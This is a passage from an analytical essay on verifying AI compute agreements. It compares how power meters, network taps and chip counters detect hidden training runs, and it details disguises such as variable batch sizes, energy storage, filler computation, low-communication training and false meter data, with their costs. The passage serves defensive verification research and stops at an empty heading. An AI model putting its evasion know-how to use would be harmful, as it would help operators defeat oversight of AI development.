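Kimpson and colleagues instead use a tracker, borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, that follows the peak as it moves. The tracker divides the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and considers 23 possible rhythms in each frame. It gives each rhythm a contrast, the natural logarithm of its power divided by the median power in that frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

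V = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of steps between neighbouring rhythms) ÷ 36

The subtraction penalises a path that jumps about. Inference also produces peaks, but they come and go at random, so no slowly changing path can follow them. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91, which 1 per cent of facilities without the large training run would exceed.

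At that false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every undisguised run under mild drift and 96 per cent under the strongest drift tested. The meter can be basic, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32 per cent, because averaging over a whole cycle removes most of the swing.

The tracker detects a schedule, whatever computation produces it. A related test ran three classifiers on five simulated loads that were not training, including an inference service whose requests arrived in regular bursts. Each classifier mislabelled at least 97 per cent of each load's recordings as training. A real processor can also produce its own rhythm. The researchers found a slow oscillation on an A100, an older data-centre chip, caused by the chip's power controller.

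### The price of breaking the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues then let the simulated operator, who had full knowledge of the tracker, try eight disguises. Four disturb the timing of the steps, one shifts the cadence, two reshape the rise and fall of power within a step, and one mixes the run with other jobs. The tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of runs in 43 of the 46 settings they tried.

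Two of the three exceptions used irregular idle time. At best this hid 24 per cent of the five-minute windows, and it lengthened a 100-day run to 259 days. Adding even more idle time hid fewer windows.

The mixing result offers limited reassurance because the simulated operator mixed the large run with more training and fine-tuning, not with inference. In a separate, more relevant test, all three classifiers caught every run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. But nobody has simulated a run that takes up only a few per cent of a busy inference facility.

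The remaining exception varied the amount of data that each step processes. It hid 55 per cent of windows, and a second form of the same disguise hid 73 per cent. Neither needs any idle time, so the chips process as much data per hour as before. The operator loses learning instead. A step that uses more data gets a more accurate gradient, but with diminishing returns. In the standard model that the researchers use, a step on a batch of size B makes

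progress = B ÷ (B + N)

as a fraction of what a perfectly accurate gradient would achieve. N, the noise scale, depends on the model and the data. Progress per unit of data is therefore proportional to 1 ÷ (B + N). In the researchers' test run, the ordinary batch was 8 units and N was about 14. A step eight times as large makes only 22 ÷ 78, or 28 per cent, as much progress from each unit of data.

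The researchers measured how much extra computation the disguise requires by training a small language model with 30 million parameters. The first form of the disguise needed 267 per cent more computation to reach the same quality, compared with the 163 per cent that the formula predicts. The second form needed 93 per cent more, or 81 per cent after the researchers retuned the training settings. The second form is more relevant to a verifier because it needs less computation and hides better, so an informed operator would choose it. With it, a 100-day run would take 181 to 193 days.

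That penalty may not hold for a large model. For the first form, the formula gives a penalty of 53 to 184 per cent, which shrinks as the noise scale grows relative to the batch.

A training run also has to stay hidden for much longer than five minutes. To judge a whole day, the researchers calculate p for each window, the share of the time a permitted facility would score at least as high. Each window contributes a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p), which is 5 when p is 1 per cent and about 0.7 when p is 50 per cent. The verifier multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, which keeps the chance of ever accusing a permitted facility at about 0.1 per cent.

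This test caught every run using the first form within six hours. For the second form, it caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. In 25 of the 26 runs still undetected after a day, the evidence was not growing over time, so this test would never have caught them. A more thorough search for the rhythm raised detection in single windows only from 28 to 36 per cent.

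The 87 per cent is an average over runs with many different cadences, and the disguise works only for some of them. Model size, hardware and the layout of the job largely determine the cadence, but an operator with some freedom to choose it would successfully disguise more than 13 per cent of runs.

Irregular training steps defeat a detector that looks for a rhythm, but they should do little against a network tap that measures traffic volume or an on-chip counter that measures memory use. A gradient has the same number of entries however much data went into it, so every step still ends in a burst of traffic of the usual size. The optimiser's extra numbers also stay in memory. This is one of the better arguments for combining channels, although it remains an inference because Kimpson and colleagues modelled only the power meter.

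### Flattening the signal with a battery

Energy storage, by contrast, leaves the training run unchanged. A battery or a bank of capacitors between the chips and the meter charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute, so the meter records a steady load. Training runs at full speed and the model learns just as well, so the operator pays only for equipment, wear and the energy lost in each cycle.

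The amount of storage is small. To flatten a regular cycle completely, each processor needs

energy = power swing × cycle length × share of the cycle spent computing × share spent communicating

In Kimpson and colleagues' model, a processor's power peaks at 850 watts above its fixed overhead and falls by 30 per cent, or 255 watts. If the processor computes for 70 per cent of a one-second cycle, the energy store has to supply about 54 joules per cycle to keep the power draw level. Fine-tuning has deeper and slower swings, so the store would have to supply about 218 joules for a two-second cycle.

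Commercial equipment already reaches the lower figure. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack power supply with 65 joules of capacitor storage per processor. When Nvidia trained a language model with the old and new supplies, the new ones removed most of the variation in power drawn from the grid and cut the peak by 30 per cent. Power still rises and falls inside the rack, and Nvidia designed the internal wiring to tolerate this.

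Smoothing power draw need not be expensive. In *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) built a rack unit that buffers 10 kilowatts from $3,500 of parts. It works with any training job and needs no software changes. For a processor that draws 1.1 kilowatts, the parts would cost about $385, or just over 1 per cent of the $30,000 per chip implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing chips. Installation and maintenance would add to this.

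Flattening a whole site's power draw is harder than flattening a rack's. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes high-performance control of large batteries as an unsolved problem. Imperfect smoothing may not be enough to hide a run, because the tracker compares the rhythm with the rest of the signal rather than with a fixed level. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that removed half the swing near the cadence, detection fell by at most two percentage points. For cadences in the middle of the range, removing 90 to 100 per cent of the swing cut detection to between 45 and 63 per cent.

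The verifier can move the meter, or add another, between the store and the chips, where the load still swings. It can also meter the store itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to cancel the swing, so its current shows the rhythm it removes from the facility's. Either meter is fairly easy to add if the store is a separate battery serving the building or a row of racks. If the capacitors are inside the rack's power supply, as in Nvidia's design, the verifier has to install the meter inside the rack. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of such equipment, finds that rack-level storage is the most developed of the options close to the chips, so verifiers should plan for that case.

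Energy storage neither adds nor removes evidence in the network traffic or the on-chip counters, contrary to the claim that hiding in one channel disturbs another. Gradients still cross the network, and the counters still register the computation. A verifier with only a facility power meter could lose all its evidence, while one that also had a good network tap or trustworthy counters would lose only one of its two or three channels. Storage therefore supports combining channels, because hiding training from the meter doesn't make the other channels more likely to miss it.

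### Total energy is a weak backstop

A battery can shift energy in time but can't remove it from the bill. It might seem that a verifier could ignore the rhythm and check whether the facility used more energy than its declared work requires. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work such a check would miss. Their answer depends on how much energy one arithmetic operation needs, which varies with the precision of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them, and the voltage. In simplified form, the energy check allows

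hidden work ≤ (declared work × range of its energy per operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

An operator who is hiding work runs the declared work as efficiently as possible. The verifier has to allow for an honest operator who runs it inefficiently, so the hidden work can use the difference in resources. That difference grows with the amount of declared work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

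With ranges measured on A100 processors, the upper limit on hidden work is 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed that capacity because the hidden work may use a faster number format. A real schedule may never reach this limit, but one that matched the expected energy still hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity. The limit falls to 5.9 per cent if the verifier can impose the strongest extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under the observed conditions. Energy alone is therefore a poor substitute for the missing rhythm, though it becomes useful to a verifier with substantial access.

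### When smoothing is ordinary equipment

A flat power signal is not suspicious in itself, because electricity companies want data centres to draw steady power. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, shows power readings from a large training job in which most of the variation lies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines and groups of generators can resonate at frequencies in that range. In a large facility, the power swings reach tens of megawatts or more, and resonance could damage generators or destabilise the grid.

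Electricity companies can limit how fast a customer's power demand changes and how much it oscillates within a band of frequencies. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) gives a typical limit covering 0.1 to 20 cycles per second, which includes the tracker's whole search range. It also summarises recommendations to make limits on oscillation a condition of connecting to the grid. An operator could therefore be required to suppress the signal that another authority wants to measure.

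Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies. In the first, software fills the dips in power with extra matrix multiplications and backs off when training resumes. It slowed training by less than 5 per cent and could raise power to the chip's rated maximum. They say the software may need adjusting for each job "to ensure that the primary power patterns are well hidden". Someone disguising a training run would want to hide the same patterns.

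This method leaves traces elsewhere. Monitoring activity every millisecond took up many of the host computer's processor cores and much of the capacity of the link between host and chips. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters include traffic on that link, so filler aimed at the power meter could disturb a counter. But the disturbance depends on the design. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a lighter version that times tiny test programs on the chip to find out whether it is busy, and reacts within about five milliseconds. Oracle also points out that it is hard to tell from ordinary power and utilisation readings whether a chip is busy with training or with filler, so the filler blurs two of the counters as well as smoothing the power signal.

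Kimpson and colleagues included a form of filling among their eight disguises, and the tracker detected every run at every setting. This is hard to reconcile with the smooth traces the engineers report. One likely reason is that the simulated training run replaced a noisy inference service, so even a small remaining ripple stood out against a quiet background. A simulation with more genuine inference behind the same meter would help test this explanation.

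The second remedy is built into the processor. Nvidia's GB200 can hold its power above a set floor by burning energy when there is too little work. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90 per cent of rated power on their recorded training job, energy use rose by 10.5 per cent. Short peaks can still exceed the rated power by 10 per cent, so the chip's draw can vary by at least 20 per cent of its rating. Unlike a battery, a power floor changes the processor's own draw, so moving the meter closer doesn't recover the original swing. The floor should not affect network traffic.

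The companies disagree about how long the feature lasts. Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use, and doesn't consider it a practical long-term solution. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a processor's usual five years, but want evidence from real training jobs.

The third remedy is rack storage, which they recommend combining with smoothing on the chip. Suppliers are also moving toward storage. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a future power system in which capacitors and batteries together isolate the grid from swings in the processors' power draw.

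A facility that has declared only inference has a weaker excuse for smoothing its power draw. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference doesn't create the repeated fluctuations that training does, so an operator running filler around the clock would be wasting energy to smooth out fluctuations the facility shouldn't have. Energy storage is harder to object to, because it comes with the rack whatever the rack is used for. Many sites will also switch between permitted training and inference. Smoothing equipment is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and an agreement would do better to settle in advance where the meters go and which smoothing features may be on.

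### Communicating less often

In a method called DiLoCo, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many steps, then average their changes. Developers want this to train across distant sites with slow connections.

Traffic between the groups falls sharply. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that earlier projects trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with up to 500 times less communication than usual. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports about 3,000 times less when the exchanges are also compressed, though on only two to four machines.

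The reported harm to learning varies. The nanochat paper cites results in which up to eight groups matched ordinary training on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but adds that few studies have tested how such models perform on practical tasks. *AutoLoCo* (2026) finds a clear gap in its own comparison. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.723 on new text, while DiLoCo reached 2.802. An improved version that chooses when to synchronise reached 2.784 with 73 exchanges instead of 100. DiLoCo's perplexity was about 8 per cent worse than that of ordinary training, and the improved version's was about 6 per cent worse. This penalty appears much smaller than the penalty for irregular steps, and the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training has been narrowing.

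The method changes little within each group. If a group spans several servers, its chips still exchange gradients at every step, and a tap inside the group would record them. The disguise works best for a model small enough to train inside one server, because then almost no traffic leaves the server between exchanges with other groups. The method therefore avoids the taps between servers, which Baker and colleagues consider easier to install.

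Tapping the traffic inside a server might not reveal training either. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the traffic's pattern separates training from inference, since both spread large models over several chips. A tap that captures the contents would have a better chance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that extra taps on the internal network could record the arrays of numbers used in the computation. Even a rare exchange might then be recognisable as a model update, if the operator had to leave it unencrypted.

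Exchanging updates less often also makes the physical bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart favour less effective. A limit that blocks ordinary gradient exchange has to be hundreds of times tighter to block DiLoCo, and at some point the tighter limit will also restrict permitted inference.

The facility's power signal weakens too, because groups that don't wait for one another drift out of step and their power swings partly cancel, like those of independent copies of an inference service. The tracker would have to find several faint rhythms instead of one strong one. Kimpson and colleagues excluded training without synchronous steps from their main results, but they did simulate a single run with a loose, drifting rhythm. Their three classifiers detected 47, 59 and 100 per cent of the recordings. Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to adopt less synchronous training for the sake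 of the grid, so this disguise may also become normal practice.

The counters offer the best chance of catching such a run, because each chip still performs forward passes, backward passes and updates, and still stores the optimiser state. If anything, each group needs extra storage for the weights from the last exchange, so that it can calculate how much they have changed. As with batteries, the disguise leaves one channel largely intact and does not conspicuously disturb it.

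### Masking one emission at a time

Computer security has a long history of masking such signals, but there the person hiding them is usually the defender, protecting passwords or encryption keys from a spy. Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2024) observe in *FriendlyFoe* that most protections suit one kind of leak and are hard to transfer to another. Their method trains a neural network to add misleading variation, but they still build a separate version for each signal.

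One version is hardware that protects against spying through shared memory by inserting delays within nanoseconds. The other masks the computer's power use by adding computation, inserting idle time and changing the clock frequency, and it works with samples 20 milliseconds apart. It cannot control delays a million times shorter. This fits the hope that each channel needs its own disguise.

However, both masks work by changing what the computer does. Extra computation, idle time and clock changes would also alter the utilisation and clock readings from on-chip counters, which could make them look more or less suspicious. Nam and colleagues also report that their masks remain effective when the spy retrains a classifier on masked signals, so a verifier can't assume that collecting examples of a disguise will always defeat it.

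Rahman and Tajdari's desktop experiment is the only direct measurement of a disguise in one channel disturbing another, and the extra signal mostly appeared where the verifier didn't need it. They tried disguises from 14 families, and four of these clearly raised the power used by the rest of the computer. In three of the four, the counters had already caught essentially all of the training. In the fourth, training diluted with inference, the counters missed about 13 per cent. Low-utilisation training, one of the counters' two main weaknesses, was not among the four.

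### Less training per hour

Some disguises weaken the signal in every channel because they reduce the training activity that all the channels record. The simplest is to train for less of each hour. If a chip spends a tenth of its time training and the rest on genuine inference, training accounts for about a tenth of its energy use and counter readings, and the chip exchanges a tenth as many gradients as it would if it trained full time. The operator doesn't need a separate method for each channel, and adding another sensor doesn't change the proportion of activity that comes from training.

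Making each update smaller has a similar effect. Low-rank adaptation weakens the evidence in the current probe and the memory counter, and it should also shrink the network traffic, because the chips exchange gradients only for the added weights. If those amount to 1 per cent of the model's weights, each exchange is a hundred times smaller. The method limits what the model can learn, so it suits adapting a model better than building one.

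Larger, less frequent steps also leave less evidence, because the chips process more data between updates and so gradient exchanges, power dips and optimiser updates all happen less often. Kimpson and colleagues' formula applies here too, and beyond a certain size the larger steps waste data. The verifier can extend the tracker to slower rhythms, but needs longer recordings to resolve them.

An operator with many chips can make up for lost time by using more of them. Ten times as many chips, each training a tenth of the time, do the same work in the same number of days, apart from the overhead of coordinating them. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state can split a large job into small, innocent-looking ones, because it controls the whole facility and no cloud company is comparing its customers' accounts. But using more chips for the job increases communication, unless the operator also exchanges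 updates less often and accepts the loss in learning.

The best defence against thin training is probably to limit how much of it can fit. Kimpson and colleagues' energy bound gives a rough idea of scale. If their strongest checks worked equally well on a modern facility, energy readings would leave room for hidden work equal to 5.9 per cent of capacity. At that rate, a run that would occupy the whole facility for 100 days would take about 1,700 days, or more than four and a half years, but a five-day run could finish in 85 days.

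## Whether a detector can notice the disturbance

A disguise that disturbs another channel helps the verifier only if some test can distinguish the disturbance from ordinary variation. Two kinds of test could do this, and they detect different kinds of cheating.

A consistency check tests whether all the readings could be true of one machine at the same time. If a chip reports 300 watts while a sealed meter on its cable shows 600, at least one reading is false. A joint test checks whether permitted work produces the observed combination of readings. For example, heavy network traffic with low power draw may be physically possible but very rare in a service that only answers requests.

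Consistency checks can expose forged counters, but not real training that the operator has slowed down, diluted or rescheduled, because the readings then come from a real machine and agree with one another. The disguises in the 2026 experiments were all real computation, so the case for combining signals depends mainly on the joint test.

### Readings that cannot all be true

Forged counter readings are a realistic worry. Nvidia's H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic on its fast links, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But the paper rates these counters the weakest option against an adversary, because they were built for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them. Gargiulo and Kulp also warn about replayed recordings. To guard against this, Rahman and Tajdari suggest tying each signed reading to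 a new random number, so that an old recording would no longer match.

An external meter offers a cross-check, and research on electricity grids shows how far cross-checks can go. A grid's control centre works out the state of the network from many meters and rejects readings that don't fit. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how false readings can pass this test. They use a simplified, linear model of the grid:

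z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the list of unknown quantities, H a table of how each reading depends on each unknown, and e the meters' errors. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, which measures how far the readings are from the values implied by the estimate, and raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold.

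Suppose an attacker adds false amounts a to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the readings look just as they would if the true state were x + c. The best estimate shifts by c, and the residual stays the same:

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

In a simple example, a data centre has two racks, each with its own meter, and a third meter measures the feed that supplies both. The two unknowns are the racks' true loads, 40 and 60 kilowatts.

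| What the operator forges | Rack A | Rack B | Feed | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 | 100 | Perfect fit |
| Rack A | 30 | 60 | 100 | Every reading is 3.3 out |
| Rack A and the feed | 30 | 60 | 90 | Perfect fit |
| Racks A and B | 30 | 70 | 100 | Perfect fit |

Sealing the feed meter protects the total but not the split between the racks. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable change. Here m − n is 1, so an attacker who controls any two meters can find one.

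The verifier therefore has to secure at least as many meters as there are unknowns, and they have to be the right ones. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements", from which the control centre can work out every unknown, is necessary and sufficient. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) gives methods for finding the smallest set of meters to secure when only chosen unknowns need protection. A verifier who cares only about total power has to secure just the feed meter.

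Liu and colleagues stress that their attack is hard to carry out, because the attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often, and alter readings from meters that may be in guarded substations. But in a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, altering the readings from ten was usually enough to falsify one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. A data-centre operator would face fewer obstacles, because it designed the layout and has access to every meter that the verifier hasn't sealed.

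The same limit applies to a chip's readings, although the relations between them are not linear. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the residual as the distance between the readings and the set of all readings that physics allows. False readings inside that set pass the check. An attacker doesn't need to know the exact system to produce them, since Xiao and Weng constructed such readings from past measurements and the general form of the equations.

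For a monitored chip, a sealed power meter mostly protects the power reading. Many levels of memory use are compatible with the same power draw, so a false memory reading might never conflict with the meter. To check memory, the verifier would need something like Monfared and colleagues' test, which fills part of the memory with random data. An unmetered battery makes the problem worse by adding another unknown, which a meter on the battery would remove.

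When the operator disguises the work itself, the state x really changes and every meter measures it correctly. The residual therefore stays within its normal range, even if the verifier has sealed every sensor.

The desktop experiment seems to contradict this, because some of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises did change the relation between the chip's power reading and the wall meter. Including the disguised runs changed the best fit for wall power from a constant plus 0.97 times the chip's reading to a constant plus 1.50 times the reading. The readings were not false, but the relation left out the computer's main processor, which those disguises kept busy. A mismatch can therefore mean that the verifier's model is incomplete, and an honest operator with an unusual server could also cause one.

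### What the energy bill leaves open

A verifier can also check the readings against the operator's declaration. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues set an upper limit on hidden work by checking whether the declared work could account for all the energy used. Comparing their limits, from loosest to tightest, shows which information is worth combining.

The loosest limit is so high mainly because four factors change the energy per arithmetic operation:

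energy per operation ≈ number format × data values × memory location × voltage²

On an A100, number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.9. Where the chip kept the data made a difference of only 4 per cent in a task dominated by arithmetic. The researchers couldn't vary the clock speed, which determines the voltage, so they assumed voltage accounts for a factor of about 1.5.

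| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, declared work and its number format | 116% |
| Also the energy used when the verifier reruns the declared work | About 100% |
| Also the clock speed and memory location | 34% |
| Also assumes that hidden work costs as much as a measured part of a language model | 7.1% |
| Also assumes that the chip was warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

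Rerunning the declared work shows how much energy it should have used, but only at the clock speed of the rerun. If the operator may have used a different speed, the voltage is uncertain again and the rerun barely helps the verifier. If the verifier knows the operator's clock speed, the limit drops by two-thirds. Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for knowing the clock speed without a rerun, because they hadn't measured the effect of voltage.

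This is good evidence that two sources can be more useful together than their separate contributions suggest. Of the three channels, though, only the on-chip signals could supply the missing clock speed, which is one of the nine on-chip counters, and only if the operator couldn't forge it. The researchers also suggest locking the clocks, or placing an antenna beside the rack to pick up radiation at the clock frequency. None of these methods is ready for use, and the calculation doesn't use network traffic.

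The 34 per cent limit also depends on the verifier's chips using almost the same energy as the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s agreed within 2 to 3 per cent. If the rerun used another maker's chip and the energy gap were 0.2 picojoules per operation instead of the assumed 0.05, the limit would be about 54 per cent.

The last two rows of the table depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip. Some assumption about the hidden work is reasonable, because the lowest-energy operation in the calculation multiplies zeros, which trains nothing. But the higher-energy operations that replace it come from only two configurations of one layer of a language model. A milder assumption is that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, which Kimpson and colleagues consider highly likely for a frontier model. Combined with the rerun and the clock speed, that assumption gives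 a limit of 23 per cent, so a run that would fill the whole facility for 100 days could finish in about 435 days.

All these figures come from the built-in energy counters of single chips. A facility meter would also include the energy used for cooling and power conversion, which would loosen the limit. Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out a version for many chips, where the operator also chooses how to divide the declared work among them.

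### When each reading looks normal alone

The readings in a joint test may all be genuine, and each channel may look normal on its own. Suppose the verifier reduces each time window to one number for power and one for network traffic, and each number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. During permitted inference, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 because busy moments raise both. A disguise leaves each bell curve unchanged but removes the correlation.

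A detector that receives only one of these numbers flags disguised windows exactly as often as permitted ones, and combining the verdicts of two such detectors hardly helps. But a detector that receives both numbers can use the difference between them, which has a variance of 2 under the disguise and 0.2 during inference. For example, high power with low traffic is rare during inference but common under the disguise.

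The best joint test compares how likely the readings are under inference and under the disguise. If the verifier holds the false-alarm rate fixed and judges n independent windows together, the share of disguised runs that the test misses falls roughly as exp(−Dn), where

D = −½ ln(1 − 0.9²) = 0.83

The formula describes the trend over many windows, and misses are more common when there are few windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test misses about 58 per cent of disguised runs after one window, about 0.5 per cent after ten, and about one in 100,000 after twenty.

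A joint test can therefore be extremely powerful, but the example leaves out most of what would make the task hard in a data centre. One difficulty is that permitted work varies. If one kind has a correlation of only 0.3, the verifier has to accept that too. D falls to 0.047 for that work, and the test needs almost 18 times as many windows for the same long-run effect. If another kind has no correlation, this test can't tell it from the disguise. Equipment that smooths a site's power to help the grid could remove the correlation, because it flattens the power signal while traffic still rises and falls.

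In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) met similar problems when they compared a processor's counters with recordings of trusted runs. Scheduling stretched or shifted parts of a run, and different inputs produced different patterns, which led to false alarms. To solve this, they split each program into segments, inserted markers between them, and compared each segment with its own reference. In controlled conditions, the method detected up to 100 per cent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate as low as 0 per cent.

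But they were protecting an honest user's program from an intruder, and assumed that the intruder couldn't tamper with the counters. Under an AI agreement, the operator would insert the markers and could put them around the wrong work. The general idea still applies, because a narrow reference for each kind of work leaves less room for a disguise than a single reference broad enough to cover every kind.

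The windows in the example are also independent, but consecutive windows from one job rarely are. If the mix of requests changes over hours, twenty windows recorded within ten minutes may provide little more evidence than one or two. A verifier that treated them as twenty independent windows would be far too confident in its result, whether or not it raised an alarm.

Relations between readings can also drift as temperatures change or components slow down. A verifier can manage this drift if it knows what form the drift takes. In simulations of undisguised training, Kimpson and colleagues' tracker can follow a changing cadence because the change is gradual, and its detection rate stays within 0.04 of the best that any test could achieve on the same readings. Nobody has published a comparable model of how the relation between power, traffic and counters drifts.

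An adaptive evader can also try to copy the correlation. If the disguise restores it to 0.8, D falls from 0.83 to 0.097, and the verifier needs between eight and nine times as many windows. If the disguise restores it to 0.9, this test can no longer detect the disguise. The verifier could test other relations, such as the delay between a burst of traffic and a dip in power, but the evader may be able to copy those as well.

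### What the power–memory feature added

Of the experiments with disguised training, Rahman and Tajdari's came closest to a joint test. After the round in which they disguised training as inference, they gave their classifier the correlation between power and memory as a feature. Its detection rate for those disguises rose from 48–57 per cent to 87–100 per cent in the held-out test.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the correlation, because the researchers added a feature for cumulative energy and retrained the classifier on recordings of the new disguises at the same time. They report no ablation, a test that removes one component at a time to measure its effect. The paper does say that correlation features provide the signal needed to catch the hardest single-processor disguises that remained.

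Retraining alone may explain much of the gain. The researchers report only retraining in the previous round, and the lowest detection rate still rose from 20 to 80 per cent, a bigger jump than the one that followed the new features. An improvement of this size can therefore happen without the correlation, though the disguises in the two rounds differ, so the correlation may still have helped. The paper's description of its 166 features doesn't name the correlation, so it is unclear which of the two memory counters the correlation uses.

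Another result is weak evidence that relations between readings help a detector. On the same features, the random forest was 98.2 per cent accurate, compared with 89.8 per cent for logistic regression, which only adds up each feature's separate contribution. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the gap to combinations of features, such as the amount of variation in power combined with the speed at which memory use changes. Some of the gap could instead come from a single feature having a non-linear effect, which logistic regression also handles badly.

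Even with the correlation as a feature, the classifier detected only 42.6 per cent of diluted low-rank adaptation, the hardest case. Both of the correlated readings also come from the on-chip counters, so even if an ablation showed that the correlation helped, it would show only the value of combining readings within one channel.

### Recognising only the declared work

The joint test in the bell-curve example also assumes that the verifier knows what the disguise looks like. A verifier who doesn't know this can record the declared work, model only that, and flag everything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tried this with a current probe on one H200. The 23.4 hours of recordings include training, inference and idle time, and the work used a small language model with 168 million parameters.

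The detector is an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. Unusual points tend to be separated from the rest after only a few splits, which gives them a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to token generation, prompt processing and idle time, using 25 features of each five-second window, then used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold.

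When it had complete recordings of the declared work, the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows from each of five kinds of disguise, although it had never learned from examples of AI training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor over a day in which short bursts of training alternated with declared inference. It raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 bursts, usually within about three seconds, though in 47 cases an alarm was already active when the burst began.

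The detector only narrowly caught the hardest run to detect, in which training and inference ran side by side without pauses. The run's lowest score was 0.658, and the threshold was 0.629. A different sample of calibration recordings could have raised the threshold to as much as 0.641, leaving a margin of 0.017. The disguises were fixed in advance, so no evader tried to push the score below the threshold. They also did not include diluted low-rank adaptation, the worst case in both earlier single-channel studies.

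The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip generated tokens for only half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarms during that half-hour, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day on a single chip. The test day included no prompt processing, the permitted work that other detectors most often mistake for training.

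The method depends on the reference recordings, as Kimpson showed by changing them.

| Reference recordings | Training bursts | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| All declared work included | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Token generation only | 164 of 188 began during an alarm | Almost constant while the chip was idle |
| Idle time used to set the threshold but not to fit the detector | All 188 missed | None |

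Leaving out a kind of declared work entirely causes so many alarms that the verifier will notice the mistake. The case in the last row is more dangerous because the monitor fails without any sign. Idle time looked so unlike the fitted work that it raised the threshold above the scores for training, so training no longer triggered an alarm.

A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by training while the verifier records the reference. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold was enough to hide the side-by-side run completely. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training, but the test run would have had to resemble the hidden one to reveal the problem, because ordinary training still set off the alarm more than 99 per cent of the time. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely enough to be sure that no training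 takes place.

A detector's results also depend on when its reference data were recorded. In an exploratory test, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of token generation. The test flagged 11 per cent of the rest of the same run and 29 per cent of token generation recorded on other days. The main detector avoided most of this drift because its recordings came from several days, but a real agreement would have to last for years.

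Knowing the declared work seems to matter more than which detector is used. An ordinary classifier that learned from examples of both declared work and training on the same chip did almost as well as the isolation forest, although it detected only 76 per cent of its hardest run. Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers, which were trained on other workloads, did much worse. The hardened version flagged all the declared prompt processing, and the version trained without disguises missed the side-by-side run entirely.

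With this method, a verifier could fit one model to power, traffic and counters together, so that the model also includes how they normally vary with one another. A disguise would then have to resemble a particular declared job in all three channels at once, which is harder than just not looking like training. But a service that runs many models for a changing number of users would need many more recordings, and each added channel would drift in its own way. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip and didn't measure how the recording effort grows.

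An alarm from such a monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model. Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before anyone concludes that a state has broken the rules. A verifier using this method therefore needs an agreement that obliges the operator to declare every workload and explain any activity that doesn't match the declarations.

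## What it costs to satisfy every channel at once, and how to test it

A disguise that gets past every channel may still take too many resources to be practical. Rahman and Tajdari expect each extra channel to increase the resources needed ("The evasion cost is cumulative across layers"), but they offer no measurements to support this, and having several channels doesn't guarantee such an increase.

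### The cheapest disguise that passes everything

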